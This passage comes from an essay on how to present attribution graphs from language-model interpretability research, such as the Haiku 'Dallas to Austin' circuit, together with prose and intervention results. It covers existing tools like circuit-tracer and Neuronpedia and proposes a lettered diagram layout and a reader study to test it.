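Features chosen only for their influence in the graph did little better than random features on the first two questions, at 4.2 and 4.4 per cent. So the labels pick out something that selecting by numbers or by influence would miss.

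However, these success rates are best cases. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups (the city, the state, the capital, and every mixture of these), searched for a better strength when the usual one failed, and counted the pair as a success if any attempt worked. They gave the random features three tries and the same search. Some successes also come from amplifying the group for the answer. If amplifying features labelled "Austin" makes the model say "Austin", the label is probably right, but this isn't evidence that the model normally uses Texas as an intermediate step.

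The most direct evidence that names matter comes from the Dallas graph, which a person had also labelled. The researchers tried to redirect each of the other 49 states to Austin, comparing four ways of choosing what to amplify on the Texas side. The swap worked for 40 states with the groups from probe prompting, 38 with the human groups, and at most 6 with features chosen only for their influence. It worked for none when the researchers kept the same 22 human-chosen features but shuffled the names among them, which led them to amplify the wrong features.

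The human version is easier for a reader to take in. It has 22 features in five boxes, and its interventions amplified an average of four features at a time, compared with 96.5 for the automatic groups. But only 30 per cent of the influence from prompt to answer passes through its boxes, compared with 53 per cent for the automatic version's eight boxes. A designer who wants a diagram that people can understand will usually have to leave out more of the graph.

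The failures are also useful to a designer. Amplifying the "Kansas" groups in place of Vermont's produced Hutchinson, a city in Kansas but not its capital, which suggests that "Kansas cities" would be a better name. A swap from Indiana to Arkansas produced the meaningless "tonode" at a strength of 20 and "Little Rock" at 5, so readers need to know the strength to interpret a result. In three of the four subjects, suppressing random features reduced the original answer more than suppressing the labelled groups did. Showing that suppressing a group "removed Austin" is therefore weak evidence about that group. Readers also need to see what the model answered instead and what happened with random features.

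### What current tools link on screen

Software already makes some of these connections. Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library for making attribution graphs of publicly available models, with an interactive display on the website Neuronpedia. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, a visitor can type a prompt and have a graph to share in a few seconds. Users made almost 5,000 graphs within weeks of the launch.

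*Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, a guide to using circuit-tracer, explains that users can click a node in such a graph to select it, or hold down a key while clicking several nodes to group them into a supernode, which they can then name. For Gemma-2-2B, they can also pin a node and press "Steer" to intervene on the model. Neuronpedia has since added a way to steer whole supernodes, so users can form a group, change its activity and see the model's new output without leaving the graph. It also now shows attention steps as triangles in graphs for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, so readers can tell them from MLP features by shape.

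These tools therefore link a box to its features and to an intervention. But every action in the guide starts from a node, while a reader of an explanation usually starts from a sentence, so the writer still has to connect the two by using the same names in the text as in the graph. The steering button is also a form of dynamic linking, and it has the same weakness that appeared when students used linked graphs. A user can press it many times and watch the answer change without asking which arrow the change was supposed to test.

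Researchers have had to write new code each time they moved a result from a program that finds circuits to one that tests or alters them. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, which passes one record through all three stages. The record holds the task, the model, the method, the settings and a score for each component. If a display used this record, its diagram and the experiment would draw on the same list of components, so the two couldn't come to differ unnoticed. Seth and colleagues don't list a prose account in the record, but adding one would be a small change, with each sentence storing the identities of the components it describes.

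### The size of the matching task

A typical graph is too large for readers to connect to a paragraph of prose unless its nodes are grouped. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) reports graph sizes for FLUX.1 [schnell], a model that generates images from text. Each graph explains the activity of only one feature at one step of image generation. Even after pruning, the median graph had 310 nodes and 16,297 links for features on the image side of the model, and 493 nodes and 61,240 links for features on the text side.

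At ten seconds each, inspecting 493 nodes would take 82 minutes and inspecting 61,240 links would take 170 hours. Mazur and colleagues instead built about 150 graphs, inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each, and kept the graphs that suggested a testable hypothesis. A hundred nodes is about a third of their median image graph and a fifth of their median text graph. The supernodes in their case studies contain two to six features.

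The graphs for Gemma, a language model, are at least as large as those for image generators before anyone groups the features. So readers of a published explanation are connecting the prose to a few boxes that somebody selected, not to the full graph. A good presentation should show how small that selection is, for example with a line under the diagram such as "5 boxes, containing 22 of 1,182 features".

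### A presentation of the Dallas case

The explanation of Haiku's answer could use the supports that helped students, though this design is an inference from research on other subjects. The graph has five boxes ("Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin") and five arrows, each with a letter. It leaves out the small contribution of "state", which a note should mention. Each arrow appears beside the sentence and the result that share its letter.

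| Arrow | Sentence | Result beside it | Mark on the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Dallas" to "Texas" | The city activates features for its state. | Suppressing "Dallas" weakens "Texas". | Thin line: attention was held fixed, so this result was almost certain |
| B: "capital" to "say a capital" | The word "capital" activates features that favour capitals as answers. | Suppressing "capital" weakens "say a capital" and hardly changes "Texas". | Thin line, for the same reason |
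| C: "Texas" to "say Austin" | The state favours cities connected with it. | Replacing "Texas" with "California" changes the answer to Sacramento. | Thick line: the answer changed as expected |
| D: "say a capital" to "say Austin" | The kind of answer narrows the choice to capitals. | Suppressing "say a capital" gives an answer that is not a capital. | Thick line |
| E: "Dallas" to "say Austin" | The city also favours Austin directly, without Texas. | None | Dashed line: nobody has tested this arrow separately |

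The empty cell for arrow E shows readers that the shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" hasn't been tested. Suppressing "Dallas" weakens "say Austin", but this effect, which a reader might take as evidence for the shortcut, could come entirely through "Texas". To test the shortcut, an experimenter would have to suppress "Dallas" while keeping "Texas" at its usual level, and see whether "say Austin" still weakened. This missing experiment is easy to overlook when the graph, prose and interventions are displayed separately, as they often are in an ordinary write-up.

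Each box in the graph has one name and one colour, which the text and the results also use. Such cues usually help learners find matching parts, and the children in CENTS matched two displays more easily when both showed the same numbers. But a reader can match "Texas" with "Texas" without understanding either, much as a student might pair Fe²⁺ with Cu²⁺. A shared name also makes the graph, text and results appear to agree even if the features are grouped wrongly. Clicking on a name should therefore show the features behind it and a few of the texts that activate them, so that readers can question it.

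Readers shouldn't have to rely on colour alone to connect the graph, prose and interventions. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) gave 455 people heatmaps that marked which parts of a picture had influenced an image classifier. They tried three colour schemes, one of them designed for people with colour vision deficiencies. Visually impaired participants performed about as well as the others but differed in confidence and reported effort. The scheme designed for colour vision deficiencies did not close these gaps and sometimes widened them. Letters on the arrows would still work for readers who can't tell the colours apart.

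**Sentences attached to arrows.** Putting text beside the part it describes is one of the better-supported choices in multimedia design. The letters linking sentences to the diagram belong on the arrows because Seufert's students had to match relations as well as parts, and "Dallas activates Texas" describes a relation. However, five lettered sentences don't read like an explanation, and general remarks, such as how often the method fails to give a satisfying explanation, don't belong to any arrow. An ordinary paragraph above the diagram could include these remarks and explain the steps in order.

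**Placing results beside the arrows they test** also relies on closeness, which seems to help most when learners have many elements to connect. But an intervention rarely tests only one arrow. Suppressing "Dallas" also affected "say Austin" and the answer, which a result placed beside arrow A wouldn't show. The full result has to be available somewhere, perhaps by letting readers click on the result to highlight every box the intervention affected. It should include the strength of the intervention and a comparison with random features, for the reasons that emerged from probe prompting. It should also include the intervention method, since Seth and colleagues note that changing how a component is removed can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

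**Marks for untested arrows.** This choice has the least evidence behind it, because the studies of students didn't test anything like it. The reason for it is the specificity of diagrams, which makes a solid arrow look equally settled whether ten experiments support it or none. A different line style for untested arrows would correct that impression, but readers have to learn what it means, and some will take "not tested" as "probably false". A few words on the arrow would be clearer than a key in the corner.

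The reader sees the diagram and the sentence first, and has to predict the result before the display reveals it. Students who only watched linked graphs could stay passive. Prompts to explain helped, particularly when the first ones had blanks to fill in. A first prompt could be "Suppressing 'capital' should weaken ___ but not ___, because no arrow leads from 'capital' to ___." Later prompts could drop the partly completed sentence and just ask what Haiku will answer.

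An experiment by Mazur and colleagues shows why readers might learn more if they predict a result before seeing it. The researchers found a feature in FLUX that seems to suppress cat features when the prompt asks for a dog. Inverting this feature never turned the dog into a cat in 36 images, though a reader might well expect it to. When the researchers also suppressed the dog features, a cat appeared in 36 per cent of images. A reader who had predicted a cat from the first intervention would have a reason to go back to the graph, where other features represent the dog.

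Making predictions takes time, and a reader who can't yet follow the graph will only guess. In Seufert's experiment, students with little prior knowledge gained nothing from questions about how the representations matched, and remembered less. Prediction prompts should therefore be optional or come after a short exercise in reading the diagram. Using them also means keeping the Sacramento result out of the title and introduction, which few researchers would want to do.

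### Would it work?

There appears to be no published experiment in which readers received an attribution graph, a prose account and intervention results together and were then tested on their understanding. The expert in the ADAG study wrote labels, and the probe prompting experiments tested the model's behaviour. Labarta and colleagues did test readers, but with heatmaps. On average, their participants were right in 51 per cent of their judgements but rated their confidence at 73 per cent, so asking readers whether a diagram helped them would not be enough to show that they understood it.

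A fair test would give four groups of readers the same explanations for the same length of time.

| Group | What the readers see |
|---|---|
| Prose only | The written account |
| Separate | The account, the diagram and a table of results on three pages, with the same names |
| Linked | The lettered presentation, without predictions |
| Linked with predictions | The same presentation, with a prompt before each result |

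The readers should know roughly what a language model is but have no experience with attribution graphs. Before the experiment, each reader would have to show that they can read a small diagram and a small table of results separately. The researchers should use several prompts, not only the Dallas one, and base the questions on interventions whose results they already have.

Four kinds of question would cover most of what a reader needs.

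| Question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Which arrow does this sentence describe? | Matching prose with the diagram |
| In the same question about Oakland, what will the model answer if someone replaces "California" with "Texas"? | Using the explanation on a new case |
| Which of these claims do the results support: that Haiku uses Texas, or that it always needs Texas? | Keeping to what the evidence shows |
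| One of these boxes has the wrong name. Which one? | Checking a label against its features |

For the last question, the researchers would plant an error, such as naming a group of features "California" when they respond mainly to "Sacramento". All readers except those given only prose could look up the features behind each name.

The number of readers needed depends on the expected effect size. If the linked layout helped as much as placing text near pictures did in the meta-analysis by Schroeder and Cenkci (0.63 standard deviations), a study with about 40 people per group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If the effect were 0.3, closer to the average benefit of adding representations in mathematics, the study would need nearly 180 per group. Planning for the smaller effect is safer because an attribution graph is less familiar to most people than anything in those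 studies.

Comparing the separate and linked groups would show whether the layout helps, since both have the same information. If the linked group matched sentences with arrows better but predicted new interventions no better, the letters would be helping people find things without helping them understand the mechanism, and the prediction prompts would need improvement. The linked group might also miss the planted error in a name more often, because readers who see "Texas" in the same colour in three places may trust it more than readers who had to work out the connection themselves. In that case, designers should show the features behind each name from the start, even if this makes the page more crowded.
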